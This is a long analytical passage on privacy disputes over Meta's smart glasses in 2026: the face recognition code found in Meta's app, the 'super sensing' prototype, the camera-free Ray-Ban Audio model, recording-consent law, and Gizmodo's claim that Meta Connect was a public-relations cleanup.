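The signatories argued that bystanders cannot meaningfully consent, so people would lose their anonymity in public. Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the ACLU, said in a statement from the ACLU of Massachusetts, "Your glasses should not know my name." The signatories' examples of misuse included abusers looking for people who had left them, opponents of abortion identifying patients outside clinics, and immigration agents identifying protesters. They also warned that activists could use the glasses to find and harass company executives.

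They asked Meta to promise never to put face recognition in any wearable product. They also wanted it to disclose known cases of stalking or abuse involving its glasses and any discussions with law enforcement about them. Finally, they asked it to stop opposing laws that would require explicit consent for biometric data.

The letter's case is strongest against a system that identifies strangers, but it also says that no design change or opt-out could resolve the concerns it raises. That claim is harder to defend for a system that recognizes only friends who have each agreed to it. An abuser already knows his former partner's name, so such a system would not reveal it to him. It would still scan everyone else he looked at, but the software could delete those face templates immediately. The letter doesn't compare the risks of this limited version with its benefit to blind people.

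The signatories also raised concerns about racial bias, citing a 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as evidence that face recognition systems misidentify Black and East Asian people more often than white people. Developers have improved their software since then, and the study can't show how NameTag would perform. But even a small difference in error rates would affect many people if millions of wearers used the feature every day.

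The letter also raised the issue of trust in Meta, which has paid more than $2 billion to settle claims over biometric data and $5 billion to the Federal Trade Commission over privacy violations. Citing the Times, the signatories added that in January 2025 Meta had curtailed the privacy teams that reviewed new products and shortened their timelines. Meta's promise of a thoughtful approach depended on those reviews.

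### The code in Meta's app

On June 4, WIRED reported finding much of NameTag in the Meta AI app, the phone app that owners use with their glasses. According to Horne, Meta had added core components as early as January, a month before the Times report.

The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* reports that WIRED found three AI models in the app, one each for detecting faces, cropping them and encoding them as templates. The app also contained a process for running the models in sequence and a "Person recognised" alert. The software would compare each face with a database on the wearer's phone. It would crop and index unrecognised faces and store them on the phone for later processing.

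The treatment of unrecognised people is the most worrying part of the design. The app could have saved a stranger's face in a folder on the wearer's phone and tried again later to identify it, even if the stranger had never used a Meta service. Meta didn't tell WIRED how long the app would keep this data or whether it would ever send it to the company's servers.

Keeping the database on the phone is some evidence that Meta had a small set of faces in mind. A phone could easily hold templates for a wearer's contacts, but not for hundreds of millions of public accounts. Meta could avoid that limit by downloading only likely matches, such as people who live nearby. Meta also declined to tell WIRED whether it had already created the face profiles that NameTag would use.

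Owners couldn't use any of this. Horne reported that the feature did not appear to be enabled, so the code is evidence that Meta was preparing it, not that strangers were being scanned. The app was on more than 50 million phones, but many of those phones probably belonged to people without the glasses, since EssilorLuxottica sold about seven million pairs in 2025.

EFF confirmed WIRED's findings through static analysis, or examining code without running it. This method can show that the components were there, but not how accurately they would have worked.

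Meta first attacked the reporting. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, declined to explain the system, saying "the feature does not exist". Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, called the reporting "absolutely dishonest". The next day, June 5, Meta released a version of the app with nearly all of the code removed. It still contained a label in a debugging menu and an inactive link for opening a recognised person's profile. The following Monday, Stone said the feature was "purely exploratory" and that Meta had made no final decision.

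In his first reply, Stone may have meant that no finished feature existed, since software companies often put unfinished code in public apps and switch it on later or never. But his statement gave readers little reason to suspect that the app contained three face recognition models and the text of an alert. By July, the dispute was no longer about whether Meta was working on face recognition. *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Bosworth told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that month that Meta was exploring several uses for it, including helping people with impaired vision.

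Meta's reason for removing the code is also unclear. According to The Next Web's headline, Meta denied that the timing was related to WIRED's story, but the article reports only that Meta didn't answer questions about the reason. The one-day gap between the story and the removal makes a connection likely. EFF treated the removal as a win for the campaign but warned that deleting code wasn't "a permanent change of heart".

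Biometric Update reported that the app had also contained inactive code associated with Rank One Computing, which supplies face recognition to American government agencies. Meta removed the code after it became public, but its licence for the technology reportedly remained active, which is another reason to expect further work. Part of the code checked whether a camera was pointed at a live person rather than a photo. Companies commonly use such checks when people log in, so this code may have had a different purpose from NameTag.

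### Super sensing

On July 9, the Financial Times reported that Meta had built a prototype with super sensing, a mode that would keep a record of the wearer's whole day, whereas NameTag would tell a wearer who someone is at a particular moment. Two days earlier, Meta had announced that tampering with the recording light would disable the camera.

MacRumors' *Meta's 'Super Sensing' Prototype Glasses Quietly Record Everything* (2026) describes prototype glasses that collect sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds. The wearer can later ask the AI where she left her keys or what someone told her that morning. At one photo every five seconds, eight hours of use would produce 5,760 photos.

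In one version that Meta discussed, neither the company nor the wearer would keep the photos and sound. Software would extract what the newspaper's sources called metadata and upload it to Meta's servers for the AI to search. Metadata usually means details such as the time and place of a photo, but here it must also cover the content of the photos and sound, or the AI couldn't answer the wearer's questions.

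Supporters argued that this version would be better for privacy, and in some ways they are right, because a wearer couldn't post a deleted video and a contractor couldn't watch it. But a line of text recording that a colleague cried in a meeting and mentioned a divorce could hurt her as much as the video. Meta was also discussing whether to train its AI on data from these features. Such training would be hard to reconcile with a promise that the company couldn't read the data.

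MacRumors reported that executives didn't want the recording light on during super sensing. Other accounts said only that executives had discussed leaving it off. A light that stayed on all day would drain the battery and make the wearer unwelcome in many places, which may be why they preferred it off. Bystanders would want it on so that they could tell when the glasses were sensing. MacRumors added that Meta's existing glasses show no light when the AI analyses the wearer's surroundings.

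Continuous audio capture could cause legal trouble even where people may legally record their own conversations, because the microphones would also pick up conversations the wearer isn't part of, such as two strangers talking at the next table. It is unsettled whether Meta or the wearer would be liable.

Meta spokeswoman Dina El-Kassaby didn't deny the report. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (2026), she said that Meta doesn't comment on internal prototypes and that its glasses "need to be loved by both people wearing them and those around them". She pointed to Aria, research glasses that Meta had shown at an earlier Connect, as an example of helping people without taking photos and videos the way ordinary cameras do. Her example suggests that Meta was looking for less intrusive sensors, but it doesn't answer the question about the light.

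### Connect and the months after it

Neither NameTag nor super sensing was among the main announcements at Connect, and the joint press release contained no promise to abandon them. Techsponential's analyst report *Meta Connect 2026* described new glasses without cameras as Meta's answer to privacy concerns. These glasses can't recognise faces, but they have microphones, and super sensing uses audio as well as cameras.

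Meta's engineering post on Private Processing that day did mention related features, long-term recall and live transcription, which would do much of what super sensing is meant to do.

The Muse Charm, which went on sale on December 1, raises a smaller version of the problem with super sensing, since people in a meeting may not know it is taking notes. The European regulators' October warning about hidden data collection also applies more to super sensing than to photos a wearer takes by pressing a button. Texas had been investigating since May whether the existing glasses collect biometric data without proper consent.

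### Judging a product before its release

Meta's defenders can fairly object that its critics are condemning features that aren't on sale. Companies build many prototypes that they never sell. Meta missed the first launch date for NameTag, and super sensing may change or disappear. Nobody outside the company knows how accurate NameTag would be, whose faces it would include or whether those people would have to consent. Some criticism ignores these unknowns. For example, the ACLU coalition's claim that the technology would put hundreds of millions of Americans at risk assumes a system that can identify almost anyone.

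The objection is weaker against the request to stop, because campaigners who want to prevent a release have to speak before it happens. Some of the harm would also be irreversible, since a stalker who had learned a woman's name would still know it after Meta withdrew the feature. The Financial Times reported that Meta could add super sensing to existing glasses with a software update, so the time between an announcement and widespread use might be very short.

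In 2024, two Harvard students publicly demonstrated the use that people fear most. They sent video from Ray-Ban Meta glasses to PimEyes, a search engine for faces, and got back strangers' names, addresses and phone numbers. Meta replied that the same software would work with almost any camera. That is correct, so abandoning NameTag wouldn't prevent this kind of misuse. But a built-in feature would be available to every owner who installed an update, while the students had to build their own system.

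## The camera-free Ray-Ban Audio glasses

Glasses without a camera can't scan faces, whatever software Meta later installs on them. Ray-Ban Audio therefore addresses several of the complaints more reliably than any of Meta's other measures, because nobody has to trust a setting, a promise or an indicator light. But the glasses still have microphones, and Meta continues to sell its camera models.

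### The design

Ray-Ban Audio costs $349 and went on sale on October 13, 2026. TechSpot's *Meta's new smart glasses skip the cameras* (2026) reported that Meta compares the glasses to advanced earbuds such as Apple's AirPods. The glasses have no screen, but wearers can listen to music and podcasts, make calls and talk to Muse. According to TechRadar's *Perv glasses no more?*, the glasses also support Dolby Atmos, a surround-sound format.

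The battery lasts up to 12 hours. The Straits Times said the glasses weigh as much as a golf ball, or about 46 grams. They come in two styles, the squared Burbank and the Clubmaster, which has a heavy brow and an open-looking lower half. Kashif noted that smart glasses don't usually have a lower rim as thin as the Clubmaster's.

Before the launch, Tech Times UK's *Meta's Answer to 'Pervert Glasses' Backlash Is Camera-Free Smart Glasses* (2026) reported that the glasses would have six microphones. That would match the latest Ray-Ban Meta, so Meta doesn't seem to have cut back on microphones when it removed the camera.

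In the United States, a wearer can ask Muse to shop or make an appointment. But because the glasses have no camera, the assistant can't translate a menu or identify a plant. It also can't read a letter aloud, which removes one of the best reasons for a blind person to buy Meta's glasses.

Zuckerberg doesn't want to give up those uses. In Stern (2026), *Exclusive Mark Zuckerberg interview*, the technology journalist Joanna Stern described his vision of a personal agent in most people's glasses, "seeing what we see, hearing what we hear". An agent in Ray-Ban Audio could hear what the wearer hears but not see what they see, because the glasses have no camera.

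### Which complaints the missing camera answers

| Complaint | What changes with Ray-Ban Audio |
|---|---|
| Secret photos and videos of strangers | The glasses can't take any |
| Wearers who cover or disable the recording light | No longer matters, as there is no camera |
| Contractors who see intimate images | The glasses send no images |
| Face recognition by the glasses | Impossible |
| Staff who hear voice requests | No change |
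| Secret sound recordings | No change |
| Meta's use of photos from Facebook and Instagram | No change |

The last complaint comes from a proposed class action that two families filed in September. According to Tech Times UK, they allege that Meta extracted biometric data from photos on its social networks to develop NameTag. Removing the camera from one pair of glasses doesn't address this complaint, which concerns photos that Meta already has.

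The missing camera would make a large difference for the women in pickup videos. Those videos attract viewers because they show a woman's face and her discomfort, so an audio recording of the same conversation would probably find a much smaller audience. It could still do harm, since a microphone would also have recorded the phone number that Dilara gave the man aloud.

The bigger limitation is that wearers choose which pair to buy, and a man who wants to film women secretly won't choose Ray-Ban Audio while Meta still sells camera glasses. The camera-free glasses therefore mostly protect bystanders from people who had no plans to film them. That still has some value, since these owners might otherwise have casually photographed strangers or sent Meta a photo of a friend's living room.

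### What the microphones pick up

The microphones pick up anyone close enough, but Meta designs its glasses to favour the wearer's voice. In July, Zuckerberg told the magazine Complex that he had taken business calls on a jet ski without the other person noticing. He credited a microphone in the nose pad (Fortune, 2026). TechSpot wrote that the six microphones on the latest Ray-Ban Meta reduce background noise by more than 90%. Ray-Ban Audio probably works similarly.

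Several microphones can separate voices because sound reaches them at slightly different times. The wearer's mouth is about equally far from both arms of the glasses, so her voice reaches the microphones on each side at about the same time. The voice of someone sitting beside her reaches the nearer side roughly 0.4 milliseconds earlier than the other. Software can use such differences to strengthen her voice and weaken the other person's, though someone who speaks loudly may still be intelligible. The hearing aid feature that Meta and EssilorLuxottica announced at Connect has to do the opposite and make other people easier to hear.

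Muse begins listening only when the wearer says "Hey Meta" or presses a button, according to TechSpot. But the glasses must already be processing sound to recognise the phrase. Voice assistants normally do this with a small program on the device, which compares the last second or so of sound with the phrase and discards whatever doesn't match. The device sends the request only after a match, in this case through the phone to Meta. During a call, the sound goes to the person at the other end, as with any headset.

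Meta's existing rules for voice requests presumably apply to Ray-Ban Audio, so the company would keep recordings by default and reviewers could hear them. The Decoder's *Meta Ray-Ban smart glasses now record your voice by default* mentions that owners of earlier models could turn voice control off completely. If Ray-Ban Audio has the same setting, owners could use it to avoid accidental recordings and rely on the button instead.

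Ray-Ban Audio gives bystanders no clear signal that it is recording sound, and the camera models probably don't either when they record only sound. Meta describes their recording light only in connection with photos and videos, and a help page for the Display says the light comes on when "the camera is active", so it may stay off during a call or voice request.

Meta could add a light that shows when the microphones are in use, much as smart speakers light up when they detect their wake phrase. But if it also came on for phone calls, bystanders would see it so often that they might learn to ignore it. A light that came on only when the glasses stored or transcribed other people's speech would be more informative.

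Meta's comparison with phones is much stronger for sound than for video. A phone in a shirt pocket can record a conversation for hours without anyone noticing, so Ray-Ban Audio gives a determined eavesdropper little new ability. The greater change would come from the transcription and recall features Meta is planning for its glasses, which could lead ordinary owners to keep searchable records of conversations they would not otherwise bother to record.

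### Laws that require everyone's consent

In most of the United States, the wearer's own consent is usually enough to record a conversation, but about a dozen states require everyone's consent for at least some private conversations. Section 632 of California's Penal Code protects "confidential" communications, which exclude those where the speakers should expect someone to overhear or record them. Dinner at a friend's house would usually qualify, but a loud conversation in a queue probably wouldn't. Massachusetts law focuses more on whether the recording is secret. In *Commonwealth v. Hyde* (2001), the state's highest court upheld the conviction of a driver who had secretly taped police officers during a traffic stop. The court observed that he could have told the officers or held the recorder in plain sight. Wearing glasses openly may not be enough under that rule if they give no sign that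 they are recording.

An ordinary request to the assistant is unlikely to break California's law, which covers intentional recording. A wearer who asks about the weather while her friend is talking doesn't intend to record the friend. If the glasses start recording by mistake, she hasn't intended to record anything, and the friend's complaint would be mainly against Meta. In January 2025, Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a class action alleging that its assistant Siri had recorded private conversations after being activated by accident. Apple denied wrongdoing, and the settlement doesn't establish that such recordings are illegal, but it does suggest that they carry a large financial risk.

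Live transcription is harder to defend, because the wearer turns it on to capture what other people say. In a state that requires everyone's consent, the wearer would need to ask before using it in a private conversation. The law is less clear if the software writes down the words and immediately discards the sound, since a court would have to decide whether that counts as recording. A spoken notice from the glasses, like the one many companies play at the start of a phone call, would avoid much of this uncertainty, though it would be awkward in social settings.

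### Whether bystanders can tell the difference

Ray-Ban Audio looks different from Meta's camera glasses. Tom's Guide's *Smart glasses vs. regular glasses* describes the camera as a small dark circle in the frame, visible to someone who looks closely. Ray-Ban Audio has no such circle, and its frames are thinner. But few people can inspect a stranger's glasses on a train, and tinted lenses or a dark frame make the circle harder to find.

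Meta has also worked to make the camera inconspicuous. On one product page, it promises camera glasses so sleek that "no one realizes they're there until you start recording". That may appeal to buyers who don't want to look like they are wearing a computer, but it makes it harder for bystanders to recognise a camera pair and know that other pairs are harmless.

As a result, wearers who aren't filming can be accused of it. The Economist's *How tech firms hope to beat the backlash against ‘pervert glasses’* (2026) opens with a correspondent who had lost the charging case for his Ray-Ban Metas and wore them only as sunglasses. At an open-air performance of *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, the parent of a young actor accused him of secretly filming the play. The suspicion was reasonable because his glasses had a camera, and the parent couldn't tell that it no longer worked. Owners of Ray-Ban Audio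 may face similar accusations, although they can point out that their glasses have no camera lens.

Mistaking camera glasses for camera-free ones could be more harmful than the reverse. Now that Meta sells a camera-free pair, a wearer challenged about his camera glasses can claim that they only play music. To check this, the challenger would have to know where the lens should be. All the Meta glasses sold before Ray-Ban Audio have cameras, so for some time a bystander who assumes that a pair has one will usually be right.

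Venues that restrict smart glasses have to decide whether the rule covers Ray-Ban Audio, and the answer should depend on what they are trying to prevent. A swimming pool trying to prevent photos has little reason to ban it, but a court that forbids all recording has good reason to, because microphones can record too. New York's courts acted because of the glasses' "recording capabilities", according to TechSpot. At a busy entrance, however, staff may find it easier to ban every pair than to check each one for a camera. That would be hard on people with prescription lenses, who can't just put their glasses in a bag, and it would remove one advantage of the camera-free model.

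### Project Luna and Zuckerberg's denial

On September 15, eight days before Connect, The Information's *Meta to Launch Camera-Free Smart Glasses Amid Mounting Privacy Concerns* reported that Meta planned to release a camera-free pair, code-named Luna, in the autumn. KSL published a Reuters story repeating the report. Four days later, *Meta's CTO blames bad actors. Luna removes the camera* (Constantin, 2026) contrasted the plan with Andrew Bosworth's claim that a small number of bad actors were shaping the debate about Meta's glasses.

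Stern interviewed Zuckerberg on September 18, between those two reports, and published the interview after the keynote. She asked whether the audio glasses were a response to people who felt uncomfortable with cameras on other people's faces or didn't want one on their own. He said no. According to Business Insider's report, which the Chinese site ifeng relayed, he said such a product takes years to develop, so Meta couldn't have decided to make it two months earlier because some people had raised questions.

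This is convincing within limits. Meta could hardly have designed a new frame, tested it and prepared it for mass production since June, when criticism grew sharply after the launch of a model made with Kylie Jenner. The idea was also obvious. Amazon has sold camera-free Echo Frames since 2019, and Tom's Guide's *Ray-Ban Meta Audio hands-on* mentions Even Realities, a rival whose chief executive has criticised cameras on glasses.

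But Stern had asked about discomfort with cameras in general, not about the previous two months. In *‘Mark’*, Heer (2026) argued that Zuckerberg avoided her question by answering a narrower one, since people had questioned the ethics of cameras in normal-looking glasses for years. Business Insider made much the same point and traced the concerns back to 2021. The glasses' long development therefore doesn't rule out privacy as a motive, and may even mean that Meta had understood the problem for some time.

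Zuckerberg's flat "no" also fits poorly with Meta's statement to Reuters that privacy was not the *only* reason for the design. The recent backlash may have come too late to affect the decision to build the glasses, but it could still have affected when Meta released them and how it promoted them. TechSpot thought Meta was clearly trying to sidestep privacy concerns, but noted that the keynote didn't emphasise the missing camera. Meta had a commercial reason not to emphasise it, since praising glasses for having no camera would have undercut its promotion of the camera glasses it announced at the same event.

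### Reviews and sales

Reviewers have mostly liked Ray-Ban Audio. Bell (2026), in *Ray-Ban Meta Audio glasses review*, praised the normal looks, solid sound and much longer battery life, and called the combination "a win for everyone". The Tom's Guide reviewer concluded in *I've been testing Ray-Ban Meta Audio glasses for 72 hours* that Meta was right to drop the camera. She wasn't particularly impressed at first and didn't find the glasses very exciting, but thought that might be why she liked them.

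The main reservation was the price. The Tom's Guide hands-on report, published on the day of the keynote, called the glasses "Lighter, better looking but expensive". The price is more of a problem because many buyers already own earbuds that play music and take calls. Both October reviews appeared on release day, so they cover comfort and sound more than durability over months or bystanders' reactions.

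Neither Meta nor EssilorLuxottica seems to have published sales figures for the model by early December. EssilorLuxottica's third quarter ended on September 30, two weeks before the glasses went on sale, so its results couldn't have included them.

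## Gizmodo's case that Connect was a public-relations cleanup

James Pero, a writer at the technology site Gizmodo, wasn't convinced by Zuckerberg's denial that the camera-free glasses were a response to the backlash. On September 28, five days after the keynote, Pero argued that Ray-Ban Audio was part of a larger effort to repair the image of Meta's smart glasses, and that this effort had shaped the whole event. Other reporters had linked individual products to the criticism. Pero's claim is broader, and it is harder to prove because it depends on what Meta's executives intended.

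### The argument in steps

Pero wrote a short opinion article and didn't set out his reasoning formally, but it amounts to this:

1. Meta released its first glasses without a camera just when criticism of its camera glasses had become intense.
2. It announced Private Processing for the glasses, which showed more attention to privacy than Meta had shown before.
3. It chose women, Kylie Jenner and then Lisa of the K-pop group Blackpink, as the celebrity faces of a product that men had used to harass women.
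4. Meta is therefore "finally feeling the heat", and it used Connect to assure people that they can feel good about choosing its glasses.

| Subject | What Pero reports | What he infers |
|---|---|---|
| Ray-Ban Audio | It has no camera, and Meta claims to have worked on it for some time | Meta released it now because of the criticism |
| Private Processing | Meta announced it but hasn't rolled it out or chosen the features | Meta is taking privacy more seriously than before |
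| Celebrities | Jenner and Lisa each helped design a pair, and Jenner appears heavily in the marketing | Meta may have picked women to counter the "pervert" label |
| Connect as a whole | Meta presented its glasses differently from previous years | Meta wanted to repair its image |

The facts in the middle column are mostly sound, though the last is partly an impression. As evidence of the criticism, Pero cites the singer Lorde, who attacked smart glasses on stage, along with bans and growing political attention in the United States and Europe. The inferences are his own, and he quotes no Meta employee, internal document or marketing specialist on the company's motives.

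Pero hedges in the text, writing that showing women with the glasses "could be a subtle way" of countering the nickname. But a photo caption in the same article states without qualification that Meta is using celebrities "to neutralize public opinion", and the line under the headline describes the event as "all about public perception". Someone who read only the headline and captions would get a stronger claim than the one he argues for.

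### Jenner, Lisa and a plush mascot

The celebrity marketing began three months before Connect. On June 23, Meta launched three frames under its own name, including a cat-eye pair that Jenner, a reality television star and cosmetics entrepreneur, had helped design. Sutrich (2026) covered it alongside the Fury and the Adventurer in *Meta is supporting your anti-Prime Day shopping by launching three AI glasses*. MediaPost's *Meta Rolls Out Kylie Jenner-Inspired AI Glasses* (2026) described Jenner as the person promoting the Meta-branded product, so her role went beyond lending her name to one frame.

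According to AdNews' *Meta Glasses launch sparks surveillance backlash and advertiser reckoning* (2026), people online also criticized Jenner's endorsement, repeatedly contrasting the campaign with footage in which she complained that paparazzi made her feel constantly watched.

The June frames also lacked the Ray-Ban name. Eadicicco (2026), in *Meta is now designing its own, cheaper AI smart glasses*, treated the new line as a deeper push into wearables, a new area of competition in AI. In an earlier article, *Meta Thinks ‘Social Learning’ Can Fix Smart Glasses’ Privacy Problems*, Pero (2026) called dropping the name a bold choice, because almost everyone is comfortable with Ray-Ban and the same isn't true of Meta.

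That observation counts against his September argument. A company worried mainly about its reputation would be unlikely to replace a trusted name on its product with its own. Price and control over distribution explain the decision better. Meta did keep the Ray-Ban name on the camera-free pair, where a reassuring brand would help, but also on the new generation of Ray-Ban camera glasses.

Lisa joined at Connect. Avi Greengart, an analyst who runs the research firm Techsponential, wrote that her glasses come with a plush case and a mystery charm, the rarest being a dog wearing a cone of shame. He expects the charms to drive up resale prices. Meta also added a new colour to Jenner's frame. The cases and charms are a way to sell glasses to fans and people buying them presents, so they would make sense even without complaints about the cameras.

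Muse, the AI agent, also has a mascot. Parekh (2026) gives its name as Jolly in *AI*, a newsletter post on the event. Huamani and Ortutay wrote that it looks like a plush toy and that Meta's leaders used it on stage to help demonstrate the agent. In his last sentence, Pero mentions the "cute Muse avatar" as part of Meta's effort to win people over. He may well be right, but Jolly represents software that requests access to people's accounts. It is reasonable to worry that a friendly face might make users less cautious about granting that access, though this concern is separate from hidden cameras.

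In July, activists in London also replaced several Meta advertisements for the glasses with near-copies whose wording drew attention to the privacy problems. Rao (2026), in *Only Ray-Ban execs can see the humor in 'pervert' smart glasses ad*, reported that an executive at Ray-Ban and its parent company EssilorLuxottica responded with a laughing emoji. One emoji is weak evidence, but it suggests that this executive wasn't following any careful campaign Meta and its partner may have been running that month to repair the glasses' image.

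### What the reputation experts told AdNews

AdNews, an Australian advertising magazine, interviewed marketing and reputation specialists about the Jenner campaign in July. They had no inside knowledge of Meta, but they knew how such campaigns usually work, a subject Pero doesn't discuss.

Matt Thomas, founder of the reputation consultancy Stake, came closest to Pero's view, calling the campaign a reputation strategy inside a product launch. He thought Meta had understood that the next challenge "isn't technical adoption, it's social adoption", meaning that the glasses already work and people now have to find them acceptable. He saw Jenner's job as making them feel normal and desirable, particularly to young women, who have been slower to buy wearable technology. Alex D'Asta of the research company Cubery likewise expected her to soften the glasses' association with surveillance by connecting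 them with fashion.

Adrian Elton, a creative director, was harsher about the glasses but found the marketing unremarkable. He said that celebrity endorsement is "even older than George Clooney shilling for Nespresso" and that hiring Jenner to reach women wasn't a radical idea. He doubted that new packaging would overcome the underlying problems.

These interviews support part of Pero's argument, since two specialists independently thought Jenner would make people more comfortable with the glasses. But Thomas and Elton also gave a simpler reason to choose a woman, which is that Meta wants to sell glasses to women. A campaign with only that aim would look much the same as one meant to counter the nickname.

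Thomas warned that the approach could backfire. If people think a campaign is trying to play down legitimate concerns instead of showing how the company has addressed them, the campaign becomes part of the controversy. That happened to some extent with the paparazzi footage and the London posters.

AdNews also asked whether the glasses might damage Meta's advertising business, which brings in nearly all its revenue. That risk would give the company a much stronger reason to repair its image. Robert Nagy of the media agency Yango said that brands used to worry about which posts appeared next to their advertisements, and now had to consider Meta's hardware as well. He expected brands to move their budgets elsewhere if resentment kept growing, especially among women.

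Maija Gwynn of Lexlab disagreed. She pointed out that the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent, hadn't significantly changed advertisers' spending in the longer term. Her argument has better evidence than Nagy's prediction because it draws on what advertisers did after an earlier scandal.

### "Social norms" and "social learning"

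Meta executives have described how they expect the dispute to end. An early example was Chris Cox's 2025 remark about "social norms", which Ayobami recalled before the keynote.

Andrew Bosworth gave a fuller version in June 2026, when he took questions from reporters about the new Meta-branded frames. In the remarks Pero quoted, Bosworth said that camera phones had been controversial too, even before smartphones. "So, there is this social learning thing that has to happen," he said. He added that the glasses were popular and that people seemed to use them successfully in daily life. Meta, he said, tried to be forthright about what the glasses could do so that people nearby would "have the comfort they need".

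Cox spoke before the Swedish newspapers reported on the workers in Nairobi and before the nickname spread. Bosworth had seen both and still gave much the same answer.

This argument has some merit. People did get used to camera phones and developed manners for them, such as asking before posting a picture of a friend. Pero agreed that no company can create a consensus by itself. He recalled Google Glass, the camera glasses that the public rejected in 2013, an example of how social learning can also go against the manufacturer.

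But people adapted to camera phones through product changes and laws as well as manners, and much of the effort came from victims. Manufacturers in Japan and South Korea sold phones with a shutter sound that owners couldn't normally switch off, to discourage secret photos. England made taking photos under people's clothing a specific offence in 2019, after a campaign by a woman whom a man had photographed this way at a music festival. Bosworth's version leaves out what manufacturers contributed, which is the part Meta controls.

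If Meta's leaders believe that public attitudes will settle the matter, they have a strong reason to try to influence those attitudes. Thomas's "social adoption" is close to Bosworth's "social learning" from a marketing perspective. These remarks support Pero's case more than anything in his September article because they come from Meta's executives rather than from a guess about their motives.

### Explanations that don't need a cleanup

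Pero finds it suspicious that Meta released camera-free glasses "now, of all times". The development time Zuckerberg cited is a fair reply to the suggestion that Meta designed them in response to the summer's criticism. Greengart of Techsponential agrees with Zuckerberg that Meta started work well before the backlash, and wrote that the original goal seems to have been lighter, cheaper glasses.

Meta usually announces its glasses at Connect in September, so any new pair that was ready in 2026 would probably have appeared there with or without the backlash. The timing would support Gizmodo's case only if someone showed that Meta had moved the launch earlier or later.

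Long development times also weaken the argument about Jenner. The New York Post used "pervert glasses" in a headline on or before April 14, and her frame went on sale ten weeks later. Designing a frame with a celebrity, manufacturing it and filming the advertisements would normally take longer. Meta therefore probably signed her before the nickname caught on, although reports of men secretly filming women were already circulating in January. Meta could more easily have chosen Lisa with the nickname in mind.

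Meta had also used celebrities to sell the glasses long before this controversy. Its Super Bowl advertisement for Ray-Ban Meta in February 2025 starred Chris Hemsworth, Chris Pratt and Kylie's mother, Kris Jenner. So hiring Kylie in 2026 doesn't by itself suggest a public-relations cleanup.

Camera-free glasses also widen the market. In the Stern interview, quoted by Smalls (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg Downplays Ray-Ban Meta’s “Pervert Glasses” Criticism*, Zuckerberg said some people would want the lightest and slimmest pair, or the cheapest, and that removing the other sensors made this possible. The price claim is only half true, since Meta's own camera glasses cost less. Greengart owns a pair with a camera but mostly uses it to listen to podcasts, which supports the rest of Zuckerberg's argument.

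However, this explanation overlaps with Pero's. Some people would buy glasses without a camera because they dislike cameras on faces, so selling to them is both good business and a response to the criticism.

Meta also launched new camera glasses at the event, and Greengart noted that buyers who want cameras have "plenty" to choose from, in a very wide range of styles. This is consistent with a public-relations cleanup, because companies repair a product's image so they can keep selling it. The new models count against the idea that Meta had changed direction, but Pero doesn't claim that it had.

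The keynote is the biggest problem for Gizmodo's case. Parekh wrote that Zuckerberg was most focused on Muse and that the agent was "the real story" of the event. AP reported that Zuckerberg called Muse the "centerpiece" of Meta's hopeful outlook for AI. Meta put Private Processing in an engineering post and one sentence of a press release, and TechSpot noted that the keynote didn't emphasise the missing camera. If Connect was "all about public perception" of the glasses, Meta missed its best opportunity to discuss the features that would have impressed critics most.

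If loud reassurance and silence both count as evidence of a cleanup, nothing Meta did on stage could have counted as evidence against one. That problem remains even if, as a defender of Pero might argue, good public relations is subtle and mentioning the complaints on stage would only have spread them.

Pero could have given more weight to the NameTag memo, which shows that people at Meta have considered critics when choosing a launch date. His suspicion about timing isn't far-fetched, but the memo doesn't show that Meta considered critics when it scheduled the Ray-Ban Audio launch.

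A weaker version of Pero's thesis still holds. Meta knew that its reputation was a problem, and the criticism probably influenced which privacy measures it offered that summer and how quickly. In August, a month before Connect, Hutchinson (2026) argued in *Meta’s lack of consumer trust could derail its AI plans* that the company needed to restore its reputation before people would accept Zuckerberg's vision for AI. Pero's claim that the whole event was about public perception goes too far, and the suggestion about women is the weakest part, because ordinary marketing explains the same facts.

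The word "finally" also places Meta's response too late. Meta had been changing the glasses in response to complaints since July 7, eleven weeks before the keynote, and an August 4 trade news item was headlined *Meta Responds To 'Pervert Glasses' Backlash* (MediaPost, 2026).

### The missing apology

The day after the keynote, Mike Prospero went through the new devices in Tom's Guide's *What was missing from Meta Connect 2026?* and said he had been waiting for an apology that never came. This was close to the opposite of Pero's complaint that Meta was working hard on its image, since Prospero thought the company had skipped the obvious first step.

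In his 1995 theory of image repair, the communication scholar William Benoit sorted the ways people and companies respond to accusations into five groups: denying the offence, evading responsibility for it, making it seem less serious, correcting the problem and apologising. Meta has used several of these. Bosworth blamed a small number of bad actors, Zuckerberg stressed how few owners tamper with the recording light, and the company changed its software.

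Meta may also have had legal reasons to avoid an apology. It was contesting a proposed class action over its handling of wearers' footage, and the plaintiffs could have tried to use a public admission of fault in court. An apology to the women in pickup videos would have been less risky, since the men who filmed them were mainly to blame. But Instagram had recommended such clips, so Meta had something to apologise for there too.

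An apology would have acknowledged the people the glasses had harmed, which presenting the devices did not do. But an apology wouldn't have protected anyone, and critics could have dismissed it as more public relations.

Techsponential's report is more useful on what Meta should do. Greengart thinks the company needs to directly tackle the "reputational debt" it has built up through users' bad behaviour and its own lapses. He doesn't think the public has given up on Meta, because Ray-Ban Meta sales had increased, Muse was the top iPhone app, and people trust WhatsApp, which has encrypted messages by default for a decade. He thinks the immediate task is to keep sales going into the holidays, so that people are "delighted when they receive smart glasses as a gift, not horrified".

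He describes the camera-free glasses as Meta's attempt to split the market and "see if that helps", and he thinks it might. His report includes both sides of the dispute. Meta didn't create the glasses because of the backlash, but it could use them to answer the backlash once it had them.

Greengart also sets out three conditions that Meta should meet whatever else it does. The glasses shouldn't be able to record when nobody is wearing them, so that someone can't leave a pair recording on a shelf in a changing room. They shouldn't be able to record without notifying people, and neither Meta nor its contractors should be able to view the footage. He wants Meta to explain its design in enough detail for people to see that it meets these conditions.

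He suggests that Meta treat images that wearers send to the assistant the way he says Apple's new summary tools on its watch treat sensor data. Those tools use the data as context for the AI, never store it in a form that humans can view, and don't train on it. He accepts that Meta can't do this for ordinary photos and videos, because taking them is one of the main reasons people buy the glasses.

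### Telling image repair from protection

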